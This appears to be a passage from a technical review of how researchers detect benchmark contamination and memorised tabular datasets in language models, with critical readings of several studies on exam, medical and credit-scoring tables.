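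With a real benchmark, there are far too many orders to try. Oren and colleagues cut the file into about 50 blocks, shuffle the questions within each block, and calculate

sᵢ = log p(published order of block i) − average log p(shuffled orders of block i).

If the average of these differences is clearly above zero, the test is positive for contamination. When the order is arbitrary, the tester can set the false-alarm rate in advance, which few other methods allow.

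To check how much the detection method misses, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets. The method caught all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it became reliable at about four copies. Bordt and colleagues showed that four copies of a test set can raise scores, so a model could gain from exposure near the method's detection limit.

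Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B and three other public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The strongest result had a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline given how many tests they ran. They conclude that the models had probably not seen most of these test sets more than 2 to 10 times.

A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the file in its published order, but it doesn't show that this raised the model's score. After a negative result, the model may still have seen the questions in a different order, reworded, or a few at a time. The test also requires the file's order to be arbitrary, and Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's test files broke this condition. A loan table sorted by date would break it too. The test also requires more access than the term "black box" in the paper's title suggests,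 because the tester needs the model's probability for text that the tester supplies. Many hosted services don't provide this.

### Masked options and reworded questions

Reddy and Karmakar used only the answers of hosted models. In one experiment, they masked a wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the missing one. They also removed a long word from each question and asked the model to supply it. In another experiment, they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other MMLU questions in two ways. One version paraphrased the question, and the other referred to its subject indirectly, for example by describing an event instead of naming it. The table gives percentages.

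| Model | Original accuracy | Paraphrased | Indirect | Option recovered exactly | Word recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 | 15.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 | 15.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 | 19.9 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 | 13.1 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 21.4 | 57.8 |

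Reddy and Karmakar counted a question as memorised if the model recovered the missing word or at least half of the tokens in the missing option. On average, 72.5% of the questions met this criterion. They compare this with a success rate close to zero for random guessing, but a model can often infer missing text from context. Most people could fill the gap in "the patient's blood ... was 90 over 60", and if the visible interest rates are 2%, 4% and 8%, then 6% is a natural guess for the fourth. Working out how much of the 72.5% is memory would require testing the models on similar questions they could not have seen. An exact match on a long, oddly worded wrong option would be much better evidence of memorisation.

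DeepSeek-R1 recovered at least half of the tokens in 76.6% of the missing options, but it never recovered an option or word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar think it memorised the content of the questions without the wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program mishandled the long reasoning the model writes before its answer. That would also explain its accuracy of 29.2% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%.

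Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Reddy and Karmakar attribute the drop to the models' familiarity with the published wording. But GPT-4o did better on its own paraphrases than on the originals, and rewriting a question can make it harder or less clear. Their breakdown by subject puts the original accuracy at 66.0%, which is inconsistent with the table. The largest falls, of about 20 points, were in law and ethics. They say this agrees with the web search, but the humanities, which include ethics, had the lowest rate of the four subject groups in that search.

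Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, write the gap between original and reworded questions as

Δ = τ + b,

where τ is the effect of exposure and b is the gap that rewording would cause anyway. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, b can be large. They cite results in which models that had not trained on the test did about 21 points worse on paraphrases. To estimate b, they write a private set of questions, reword those in the same way, and measure the gap on questions that no model can have seen. They then show how the conclusion would change if b were somewhat different on the public test.

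Their more worrying result suggests that a model may have learned the answers from a test even if it does equally well on reworded questions. They fine-tuned four models on the exact wording of 100 test questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions, compared with held-back questions, but it also rose by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. A comparison of originals with paraphrases would detect only the remaining 6 points. They estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect (interval 50% to 113%). The effect of rewording also varied widely in earlier experiments, so this share should not be applied to other models.

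### Why tests of whole datasets go wrong

A signal too weak to use on one question can become clear over thousands. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that rely on this. They used 25 models and knew whether each had been trained on the data in question.

LLM Dataset Inference calculates several membership scores, including some like Min-K%, for the suspect data and for a reference set that the model has not seen. It then uses the scores to test whether the suspect data are more familiar to the model than the reference set. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no such reference set exists. It trains a small model to imitate the suspect text, then checks whether membership scores help to distinguish the suspect text from the imitation.

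*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents the third method, CoDeC. It compares the probability a model assigns to an item alone with the probability it assigns when another item from the same dataset comes first. The added example usually helps the model with unfamiliar data but can disrupt its recall of memorised data. The CoDeC score is the share of items that become less probable when the example is added. All three methods need token probabilities.

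Only 201 of the 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. The following totals combine the separate results for each method and count unclear verdicts as wrong.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |

LLM Dataset Inference often fails because the suspect data and the reference data differ for reasons unrelated to training. OLMo 2 was trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of MMLU or the reading test DROP. The method reported training on all three, at every model size. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that it detected differences in style or difficulty between each benchmark's training and test questions. The method was right in 12 of 18 cases, while answering "not trained on" every time would have been right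 in 15. A bank that compared a public table of old loans with its own recent ones would have the same problem, because incomes, products and interest rates have changed.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference fails mainly because benchmarks are small. With 2,000 texts, the small model wrote such poor imitations that a classifier using no membership scores could tell them from real text with an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9. When Zarzecki and colleagues used imitations from a model trained on almost all of each collection, this AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Few exam or patient datasets contain as much text as those collections.

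CoDeC did far better in its developers' own tests, where it separated training data from later data with an AUC of 99.9%, but the two kinds of data came from different datasets. When Zarzecki and colleagues tested it on the training and held-out parts of the same dataset, it usually gave both parts similar scores. Zawalski and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also raised the score for other MMLU questions. They warn that a high score does not prove the dataset was in the training data, because the model may only have trained on something similar.

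The medical results were no better. Seven medical models had trained on the training questions of MedQA, which come from United States licensing exams, but LLM Dataset Inference failed to detect this in any of them. It detected training on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, in four of the seven. It raised no false alarms on the test questions, but a hospital relying on it would have wrongly concluded that the models had not seen most of this training data.

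Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain how a test can miss so much. Suppose a share α of the items was in the training data, and e is the difference in average detector score between seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. A test with a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detection needs roughly

m = (2.49 / (α e))²

items. With e = 0.2, detecting that a model has seen 30% of a benchmark takes about 1,700 items, and detecting 5% takes about 62,000. With 1,000 patient cases, the smallest share that the test could reliably detect is about 39%. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula is unreliable when it calls for only a few items, so these numbers are rough. But they show why the words "no evidence of contamination" mean little without an estimate of what the test could have found.

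### Looking inside the model

Researchers with a model's parameters can also train a simple classifier to tell suspect items from reference items by the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Braun reports that an earlier version of this method, by Liu and colleagues, had an AUC of 0.70 on the Wikipedia pages, where old and new text differ anyway. On models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, its AUC was only 0.54 for one copy and 0.52 for two.

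Braun tried to subtract the part of the signal that comes from differences in the text. This worked in simulations, but on real models the correction varied more between random splits of the data than the test allowed for. Including this extra uncertainty raised the one promising p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method found no contamination in any of the models, including the deliberately contaminated ones. Customers cannot run this kind of probe on a closed model, and even on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a clean result is not yet reassuring.

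### What the buyer of a closed model can establish

A bank or hospital can find out whether a test was public before the developer trained the model. If so, it is safest to assume that the model may have been trained on it. The bank or hospital can also ask the model to continue test items or fill in masked options, using newly written items for comparison. If the model reproduces long, unpredictable passages from the test, there is good reason to disregard its score. The tester should turn off web search first so that the model can't look the passages up.

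None of these checks can show that a model has not seen a test, or how much of its score comes from recall. Comparing its scores on the public test and on new cases of similar difficulty comes closer to measuring recall, but *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) stresses that a higher score on the public test does not identify training as the cause. The new cases may still be harder, or the model may have found the public answers during the test.

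The buyer depends on the developer for anything more. A useful disclosure would cover which data the developer searched, what it counted as a match, and how the model scored without the matching cases. If the developer relied on a statistical test instead, the buyer should ask how often that test detects contamination in models the developer contaminated on purpose.

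## Have language models memorised the tables they are tested on, and does it raise their accuracy?

Reciting a table is stronger evidence that a model was trained on it than reciting most exam questions is, because a model can't guess the exact body mass index of the next patient in a file. It is harder to tell whether the model also uses the memorised table when predicting outcomes, and the evidence is mixed.

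### Reciting rows

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, ran the founding study of memorised tables. (Bordt also led the experiments with planted questions described earlier, but those are in a different paper.) They chose six tables that had been free to download since before 2021. Titanic lists passengers and whether they survived. Adult contains census records, with income above or below $50,000 as the outcome. Diabetes, also known as Pima, holds glucose, blood pressure and other measurements. The others were Wine, Iris (measurements of flowers) and California Housing. The researchers used four tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

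- The header test shows the model the first few rows of the file and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test shows several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and asks for the next row.
- The feature completion test gives a random row with one highly distinctive value missing, such as a name or a measurement with many decimal places, and asks for that value.
- The first token test also shows consecutive rows from a random place but asks only for the start of the next one. If the rows are in random order, a model that has not memorised them should do no better than always giving the commonest start.

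Both models passed the header test on all six tables. Passing shows little about whether a model has memorised the rest of a file, because the first rows are the ones that analysts print in notebooks. But GPT-4 could also complete random rows of Titanic, Diabetes, Wine and Iris, so it had memorised much more of those tables than the first rows. Neither model showed any sign of having memorised more than the first few rows of Adult or California Housing.

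Bordt and colleagues judged the results by eye, because the same number of exact completions can mean different things for different tables. GPT-4 completed 22 of 25 Iris rows exactly, but many Iris rows are nearly identical, so a model could guess some correctly. Even a few exact rows of Diabetes would be stronger evidence of memorisation. GPT-4 could also write out the whole Iris file when given the first couple of rows, which is better evidence than the 22 completions.

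Open-weight models had memorised less. Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B could continue the first rows of Titanic, Adult, Diabetes and Wine, but they usually failed on random rows, except those from Iris.

The one lending table in the study gave a different result. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released a table of credit applicants for a competition on explainable models, but requires anyone who wants the file to sign a data-use agreement. GPT-4 correctly gave the column names and their possible values. However, it completed only 1 of 25 rows, and since about 6% of the rows are duplicates, that match could easily be luck. Because of the agreement, the training data may have included articles about the competition but not the file itself. Or the file may have appeared in the training data too rarely for GPT-4 to reproduce it.

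### Changing the digits but not the task

To find out whether memorisation raised accuracy, Bordt and colleagues prepared four versions of each dataset, since an analyst can change how a table looks without changing the problem much.

The original version presents the values as they appear in the file. The perturbed version changes individual digits slightly, so a flower's sepal length of 5.1 might become 5.2, and it disguises names and identification numbers. Both prompts name the dataset. The task version leaves out the dataset's name, rewords the columns ("BMI" becomes "Body mass index") and rounds the numbers. The statistical version removes all meaning by calling the columns X1, X2 and so on and putting every number on a standard scale.

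Small changes to the digits should lower a model's accuracy if it answers from memory of particular rows. If it works from general knowledge, its accuracy should be about the same on the first three versions and lower only on the last. The prompt contained 20 labelled rows as examples, followed by a new row whose outcome the model had to predict. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on five of the memorised datasets.

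| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 | 79 |
| Adult | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 | 86 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 | 78 |
| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 | 98 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97 |

On the original Titanic table, GPT-4 beat logistic regression by 17 percentage points. Disguising the names and slightly changing the digits cut that lead by 14 points, and on the task version GPT-4 led by one point, which is within the margin of error. Testing only the original table would have made GPT-4 look far better than the standard method. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate information, since a passenger's name includes a title such as "Master", which marks a young boy. But boosted trees reached only 80%, so GPT-4 probably could not have reached 96% without having memorised who survived.

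The paper's main result is an average fall of 6 points on memorised data, which matches GPT-4's fall from the original to the task version. Titanic accounts for half of this fall, and without it the average is 4 points. Accuracy on Wine fell by 9 points, but almost all of that came with the new wording and rounding rather than the perturbed digits. GPT-4 then did slightly better on the statistical version, where the columns had no meaning. Part of the fall on Wine may be chance, because the file has only 178 wines.

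The paper also states that GPT-4 outperformed logistic regression on three of the five memorised datasets, but its accuracy figures show this for only two, Titanic and Iris. On Wine, GPT-4 tied with boosted trees but trailed logistic regression.

The Diabetes dataset is the most relevant to medicine, and memorisation seems to have helped little on it. GPT-4 could reproduce random patients' rows from the file, yet it predicted their outcomes less accurately than logistic regression, and its accuracy fell by only a point when the digits were changed. GPT-3.5 had also memorised random rows of the Titanic dataset but scored 81% on the original and 78% on the perturbed version. A model may have stored a row and still not retrieve it when the question presents the data differently from the file. Retrieval is probably much easier from a name than from a set of ordinary measurements.

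The first three versions gave nearly the same accuracy on data the models had not memorised. GPT-4 scored 67%, 67% and 68% on the FICO table, and 78%, 78% and 77% on ACS Income, a newer census table designed to resemble Adult. It did not beat logistic regression on the original version of any of the five new datasets. When the columns lost their names and natural scales, accuracy fell to 59% on FICO and 57% on ACS Income, so the higher scores had depended on general knowledge of what the columns mean.

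These comparisons have weaknesses. The version of GPT-4 that made the predictions was trained on data up to December 2023, so some of the new datasets may have been online early enough to be included. It could give the column names of one of them, Spaceship Titanic, a competition dataset from 2022. Another new dataset, on whether patients were in intensive or intermediate care, had only 102 patients. The standard error on it was 5 points, about the size of the effect the comparisons were meant to detect.

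### Multiple-choice questions about rows

A language model can be familiar with a table to varying degrees without being able to recite it. For example, GPT-3.5 could invent new rows for California Housing when given only the table's name and column names. The rows had realistic locations and the right correlations between columns, but were not copies of real ones.

Silvestri and colleagues tried to detect this weaker familiarity with multiple-choice questions. A completion question hides about 20% of a row's columns and offers five sets of values for them. An existence question shows five complete rows, only one of which is in the file. For each dataset, they wrote 200 questions of each kind, mostly about unusual rows, and counted a model as contaminated if it did significantly better than random guessing. Of eight public datasets, they flagged Adult, Titanic, Iris and the Taiwanese credit-card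 default table, but not Diabetes, blood donation, mushrooms or a telescope dataset.

They also asked the same questions about altered tables. In one version, they filled each column with values drawn at random from the real column, which produced rows that never existed. In another, they kept the real rows but replaced the column and category names with anonymous codes and left out the dataset's name. These versions can be used to check the rule itself. The table shows accuracy on completion questions, for which guessing gives about 20%.

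| Version | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, real | 20 | 52 | 35 | 69 | 81 | 39 |
| Credit, invented rows | 21 | 29 | 30 | 41 | 37 | 23 |
| Credit, anonymous | 36 | 60 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 68 |
| Diabetes, real | 21 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 23 | 18 |
| Diabetes, anonymous | 19 | 41 | 36 | 29 | 22 | 42 |

Mistral 7B did no better than chance on the real credit table but clearly beat chance on the anonymous one. Llama 70B scored 39% with the real names and 68% without them. Recognition of a famous dataset can't explain this, because hiding its identity should make recognition harder. The models more likely inferred the missing values from the rest of the row. The credit table records six months of bills for each customer, and one month's bill is usually close to the next, so a very different amount is easy to rule out. When Silvestri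 and colleagues hid half the columns instead of a fifth, completion accuracy on the real credit table fell to between 14% and 28% for the five models they retested.

The Diabetes results also suggest that a model can pass this test by reasoning about numbers. Silvestri and colleagues did not flag the real table, but three models beat chance by a wide margin on the anonymous version. Beating chance is therefore too weak a criterion for contamination. Silvestri and colleagues treat this as the lowest level of evidence and also compare the models with two baselines that favour common values. On the completion questions, at least four of the six models beat one of these baselines on Titanic and on Iris, but only Qwen 32B did on the credit table, and none did on Adult. Even these baselines ignore relations between columns, such as the link between one month's bill and the next.

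The framework returned a negative result on an artificial table that no model could have seen. But that table had no meaningful columns, so general knowledge could not help a model predict its values. A better control would be a new table of the same kind as the one being tested, such as ACS Income as a control for Adult.

The questions also never hide the outcome column, so even if the models have memorised other columns of the Taiwan credit table, the results do not show that they have memorised which customers defaulted. Silvestri and colleagues did not measure whether exposure to the table raised any model's accuracy at predicting default.

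They argue that their questions catch familiarity that recitation tests miss. When they ran Bordt and colleagues' tests on six smaller or open models, the models recited almost nothing from Adult. The argument is reasonable, but part of this comparison looks faulty. Qwen 32B completed 182 of 250 Iris rows correctly but scored 0 out of 250 on the first token test. According to the paper, both tests use the same answers, and a row can't be right if its first token is wrong.

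### Withholding a whole class

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* tests directly whether models have memorised the outcome column. In the probe described earlier, the model must label rows from a class that is missing from the examples in the prompt.

The researchers ran this probe on Claude Opus 4.6 with 17 public datasets and two artificial ones. The model recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for breast cancer and Iris, and to a large extent for Wine and a dataset labelled "bank", which is about detecting forged banknotes, not lending. The probe did not flag Australian Credit Approval, the only lending table in the set.

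General knowledge of tumours is unlikely to explain the breast-cancer result, because the prompt gave the columns numbers instead of names and labelled the classes 0 and 1. The values appeared at full precision and in the usual column order, so a model that had memorised the file could have recognised them.

But the prompt may have revealed the missing class in another way. It stated that "True means class 1 and False means class 0" and that labels start from zero. A model could use this to infer the missing class without having memorised the dataset. Given only class 0 examples, it could infer that new rows quite unlike them belonged to class 1. Given examples of classes 0 and 2 from Iris, it could infer that the missing class was 1. The eight conventional methods scored zero because they can only predict labels that appear in their training examples, so their scores don't show what a language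 model could infer from the instructions.

In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers moved two classes completely apart, but the model closed only about 40% of the gap between the accuracy of always naming the most common class and full accuracy. If it struggles to use such an obvious difference, it probably didn't identify nearly every withheld tumour by noticing that it looked odd. Memorisation remains the more likely explanation for the breast cancer result, but that result isn't the direct proof the paper presents it as. Repeating the probe with slightly changed digits, or on a new table with equally distinct classes, would help to settle the question.

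The researchers excluded the four flagged datasets from their main analysis, along with four others on which no method had learned anything. On the remaining 11, the model's average accuracy was 64%, about 42% of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common class to that of the best conventional method. The researchers did not estimate how much memorisation had raised accuracy on the flagged datasets.

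### The commonest class

A very high score can look like evidence of skill or recall when it is evidence of neither. Gorla and Puduppully compared Tabula-8B, a language model with extra training on tables, with a rule that always names the most common class. They divided their 165 datasets by type of task. In the quartile tasks, the model must choose which of four equal-sized ranges contains a number, such as the price of a house or a share. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

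| Task | Datasets | Average gain | Median gain | Share with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 64 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 46.9% |
| More than two classes | 55 | 10.9 | −0.3 | 54.5% |
| Quartiles | 46 | 35.6 | 32.9 | 10.9% |

Across all 165 datasets, Tabula-8B was right 63.4% of the time, against 48.7% for the simple rule. Most of that gain came from the quartile tasks. The typical gain was small on two-class tasks, which are the usual kind in lending and diagnosis.

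These gains are not entirely comparable between types of task, because the baselines differ. The baseline on a quartile task is about 25%, so a model could gain up to about 75 points. On the stroke dataset, about 95% of patients had no stroke, so even a perfect model could gain only about 5 points over always predicting no stroke.

For this reason, Gorla and Puduppully also report Cohen's kappa,

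κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often the predictions would match the outcomes if the model handed out the same number of each answer at random. On the stroke dataset, Tabula-8B had the same accuracy as the simple rule (94.9%) and a kappa of zero. Together, these figures mean that it predicted a stroke for practically nobody. In a group of 1,000 patients, it would miss all or nearly all of the 51 strokes.

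The result for the bank-loan dataset is less clear. The model's accuracy was 87.7%, about four points below that of the simple rule, which ignores the customer, but its kappa was 0.105. These figures imply that the model would assign about 67 of every 1,000 customers to the rarer class and be right about 13 of them, or 19%, whereas 8% of all customers belong to that class. So the model had picked up a little information. A lender that wanted to rank customers by risk would need the AUC to judge the model, because accuracy could make it look better or worse than it is.

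Gorla and Puduppully searched Tabula-8B's training tables for the datasets on which it did best, and found some form of contamination in eight of the top ten. Besides the share prices and weekdays described earlier, they found Bitcoin prices that appeared in up to four training tables, each time with the answer. They also found copies with different column names. For example, the column "kids618" in the test file on women's employment was named "k618" in the training copy. A filter that looks for identical rows of text would miss such copies.

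As described earlier, the overlap on this dataset was complete, but the 99.6% accuracy has another possible cause that the paper doesn't mention. The task is to predict whether a woman is in the labour force, and the prompts printed in the appendix include her hours of work and wage. One woman worked 1,640 hours and is in the labour force, while another has zero hours and a wage of zero and is not. A rule that checks whether the hours are above zero could get almost every case right. Because of this input leakage, the score can't show how much the model recalled.

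To separate the effects of table training from general ability, Gorla and Puduppully trained a control model from Tabula-8B's base model, Llama 3 8B, using 50,000 general instructions and no tables. Over the 119 datasets with ordinary classes, the control averaged 58.6% and Tabula-8B 63.5%. On the employment data, the control scored about 70% with the same columns, so it had not made full use of the giveaway fields. On a task of naming a Pokémon's type, the control scored 88% and Tabula-8B 99%. The researchers found that all 98 characters the control got wrong were in Tabula-8B's training data with the correct type. Direct exposure could therefore account for up to 11 points of Tabula-8B's score on that task.

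Removing five contaminated datasets reduced Tabula-8B's average lead over the control from 4.9 points to 4.1, so the known overlap explains only a small part of the lead on ordinary classification. Memorisation may account for some of the remaining lead, since the researchers searched the training data mainly for the datasets on which the model performed best. The control may also be contaminated, because the base model's pre-training data could have included any of these tables.

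The pattern was stronger on the quartile tasks. The control at first failed because it had not learned the answer format, so the researchers gave it 10,000 examples from other datasets. Tabula-8B then beat the control by 17.9 points on 12 datasets of share prices and other financial data, and matched it on the other 14. Exposure would explain this difference, but Tabula-8B may also have been better at using the adjusted closing price, which nearly reveals the answer.

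The medical data include a counterexample. At least seven of the 165 datasets appear to be copies of the Pima diabetes table. They have "diabetes" in their names or describe the same task, and the most common class makes up 65.1% of each. A table copied this widely was very probably in the training data, yet Tabula-8B scored only 68% to 71% on the copies, compared with 66% to 70% for the control. Counting one table seven times also gives it too much weight in an average over 165 datasets.

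### Well-known datasets and exact values

Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, approached memorisation by asking how many labelled cases a company must collect before a conventional model does better than a language model prompted without any training data. Ding pooled the work of 126 students, who tested two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, on 18 public tables, including credit-card defaults, German Credit, Pima diabetes and heart disease.

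The error of a conventional model usually falls with the number of training cases N, roughly as aN^(−b) + c. The language model gets no training on the table, so its error e stays constant. The two are equal at

N* = (a / (e − c))^(1/b).

Contamination would lower the language model's measured error, e, and so overstate N*, the number of labelled cases the company needs to match it. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2. If the language model's error is 0.30 on the public table, the company needs 100 labelled cases. If its error on new cases is 0.35, the company needs only 44. In the study, conventional models overtook the best version of the language model within the available data in 86% of comparisons, despite any such bias.

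In the first of two checks for contamination, Ding scored each dataset from 1 to 5 for how often it appears in public tutorials and repositories, and compared these scores with the models' errors. There was almost no relation (rank correlation −0.13, p = 0.60). But the check could easily miss a moderate effect, because it used only 18 datasets and a subjective score. Differences in the datasets' difficulty could also hide an effect.

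The second was an experiment on six of the datasets. Hiding the column names or the identity of the task had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing each number with its decile, from 0 for the lowest tenth of values to 9 for the highest, reduced the language model's performance much more. On the well-known datasets, its performance fell almost to chance, while a logistic regression trained on the same deciles lost at most 0.09 of its AUC. The deciles therefore still contained most of the information needed for the prediction.

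The language model's error rose by 0.25 more on the three best-known datasets than on the three others. Ding doesn't take this as proof of memorisation, because the model had done better than chance mainly on the well-known datasets, so its error had more room to rise there. The paper gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.35 for the difference, which excludes zero, but its limitations section contradicts this by calling the difference not significant.

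Converting values to deciles stops a model from recognising a row, but it also removes clinical information. A model that has read medical textbooks can interpret a glucose reading of 148, but from "7 on a scale from 0 to 9" it can learn only how the patient compares with others in the file. The sharp drop in performance could come from either loss. The small changes that Bordt and colleagues made to the digits separate the two effects better, because a reading of 149 means almost the same to a clinician as 148 but no longer matches the file.

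## What do credit-scoring results show once overlap is checked?

Lenders rarely publish their loan records, so credit-scoring researchers reuse the same few public tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses all five of the tables below to compare 33 methods for predicting default.

| Table | Borrowers | Input columns | Bad outcomes | Age | Where posted |
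|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 30.0% | 1970s loans, online since 1994 | UCI, OpenML |
| Taiwan Credit Card | 30,000 | 23 | 22.1% | 2005 accounts | UCI, OpenML |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 10 | 6.7% | 2011 competition | Kaggle, OpenML |
| Home Credit | 307,511 | 120 | 8.1% | 2018 competition | Kaggle |
| LendingClub | 9,578 to 1.3 million | 13 to 21 | 16–20% | loans from 2007 to 2018 | Kaggle |

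UCI and OpenML are free archives of machine-learning datasets. The LendingClub row gives ranges because researchers use different extracts. Baesens and colleagues used 9,578 loans, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* used about 396,000, and *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) drew its sample from 1.3 million.

All five tables were online before developers trained most of the language models now tested on them. German Credit is the most likely to appear many times in the training data, because it is short enough to print in full and has been a teaching example for three decades. Taiwan Credit Card is also a common example. Give Me Some Credit and Home Credit come from Kaggle competitions, where entrants post notebooks and discuss their methods. The organisers kept the outcomes of the official test cases secret, so researchers split the training file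 and test models on part of it, where every borrower's outcome is published.

A model is less likely to have seen every row of the larger tables in training. A filter like StarCoder 2's, which removed files of more than 100,000 lines, would drop the full versions of Give Me Some Credit and Home Credit but keep German Credit and Taiwan Credit Card. Smaller copies of the larger tables would still pass the filter.

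### Reciting German Credit

In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) studied whether language models can invent useful new columns for a table, such as the ratio of two existing ones. The researchers first ran three of Bordt and colleagues' recitation tests, with 25 prompts each, to exclude tables that the models had memorised.

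On German Credit, none of the four models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) completed any row or supplied any distinctive value. GPT-4o mini and Gemini got the start of the next row right 8 times out of 25, Llama 5 times and Mistral never. These hits are not evidence of memorization, because the first column describes the applicant's checking account and about 39% of applicants have none, so always giving that answer would be right about 10 times. The results were much the same for Australian Credit Approval, a table of 690 applicants with disguised column names.

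A model with no successes in 25 attempts could still have memorised up to about 11% of the rows, or some 110 applicants (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The tests also used the OpenML version, which spells out the categories in words, and a model might instead have memorised the original UCI file, which uses codes such as "A11". Larger models usually memorise more, but three of the four tested were small or cheap even for 2024, and the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was its developer's lighter model.

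It is also unclear how well the tests work on tables of this kind. GPT-4o mini completed 23 of 25 rows of a table of car ratings, but it may not have memorised them. The table lists every combination of its six features in a regular order, so a model can work out the next row from the previous ones. Bordt and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on the diabetes table are better evidence that the tests can detect memorised rows.

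### Accuracy on German Credit and other loan tables

Feng and colleagues ran one of the first broad tests of language models on credit data. They gave each model a description of an applicant and one worked example, then asked for a verdict such as "good" or "bad". They also fine-tuned a version of Llama 2, called CALM, on 45,000 examples from six datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first column is derived from the scores of models that gave every applicant the same answer, and the last shows the best published results that Feng and colleagues quote from other studies.

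| Table | Commonest class | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | CALM | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 66.0 | 44.0 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 80.4 |
| Australian | 56.8 | 42.5 | 74.8 | 51.8 | 90.2 |
| LendingClub | 80.8 | 38.6 | 76.2 | 57.1 | 77.7 |

German Credit had been online for almost 30 years, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than a rule that approves everyone. The scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test had 200 applicants rather than the 300 that Feng and colleagues list. With 200 applicants, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, too small to explain the 11.5-point gap between GPT-4 and the simple rule. The gap between GPT-4 and the specialised model is less exact, because the other study may have used different test applicants.

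CALM is a useful case because its exposure to the benchmark data is known. Its fine-tuning data included most of the German and Australian tables, with outcomes, and training went through the data five times. On the remaining applicants, CALM still did worse than always predicting the most common class. Training on a table's other rows therefore gave it little useful skill and did not inflate its score.

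Feng and colleagues describe GPT-4's performance on LendingClub as close to that of specialised systems. But both GPT-4 and the specialised model were less accurate than a rule predicting that every borrower would repay. Neither model's accuracy measures whether it can rank borrowers by risk.

GPT-4's result on the Australian table looks more suspicious. The model beat the simple rule by 18 points, although general knowledge of lending could hardly help with column names like A8 and A9. Recall could explain this, but so could the prompt. One yes-or-no column, A8, predicts the outcome for about 85% of applicants, and the worked example in the prompt showed an applicant with a 1 in that column and the answer "good". A model could do fairly well just by giving similar applicants the same answer. Feng and colleagues evaluated accuracy and bias but not whether the models had seen the tables, so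 their results cannot show whether recall played a part.

### How much recall could an AUC hide?

The LendingClub comparison in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* is a better test of ranking ability. The best of its three open models, Gemma 2 9B, had an AUC of 0.67 on 79,200 loans. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method trained on the other 80% of the loans, had an AUC of 0.73 on the same test loans. Averaging the two models' predictions gave 0.70, which is lower than LightGBM alone, so Gemma apparently added little that LightGBM had missed.

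The researchers did not test for contamination. They argue that it is unlikely because the prompt presented each loan as a list of named fields, a format the models had probably not seen. This argument is weak because a model can sometimes use a fact in a different format from the one it learned, as Wei and colleagues found with reworded biographies. The researchers probably did more to prevent recall by removing each borrower's address and job title and the date of the loan, which would have made individual loans much easier to recognise. They removed these fields partly to stop the models from using outside knowledge.

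The AUC itself also limits how much the models can have recalled. Suppose a model recalls the outcomes of a share r of the loans. It ranks the defaulters it recalls at the very top and the repayers it recalls at the very bottom, and its AUC on the remaining loans is a. It can then misorder a pair only if it recalls neither loan, so

AUC = 1 − (1 − r)²(1 − a).

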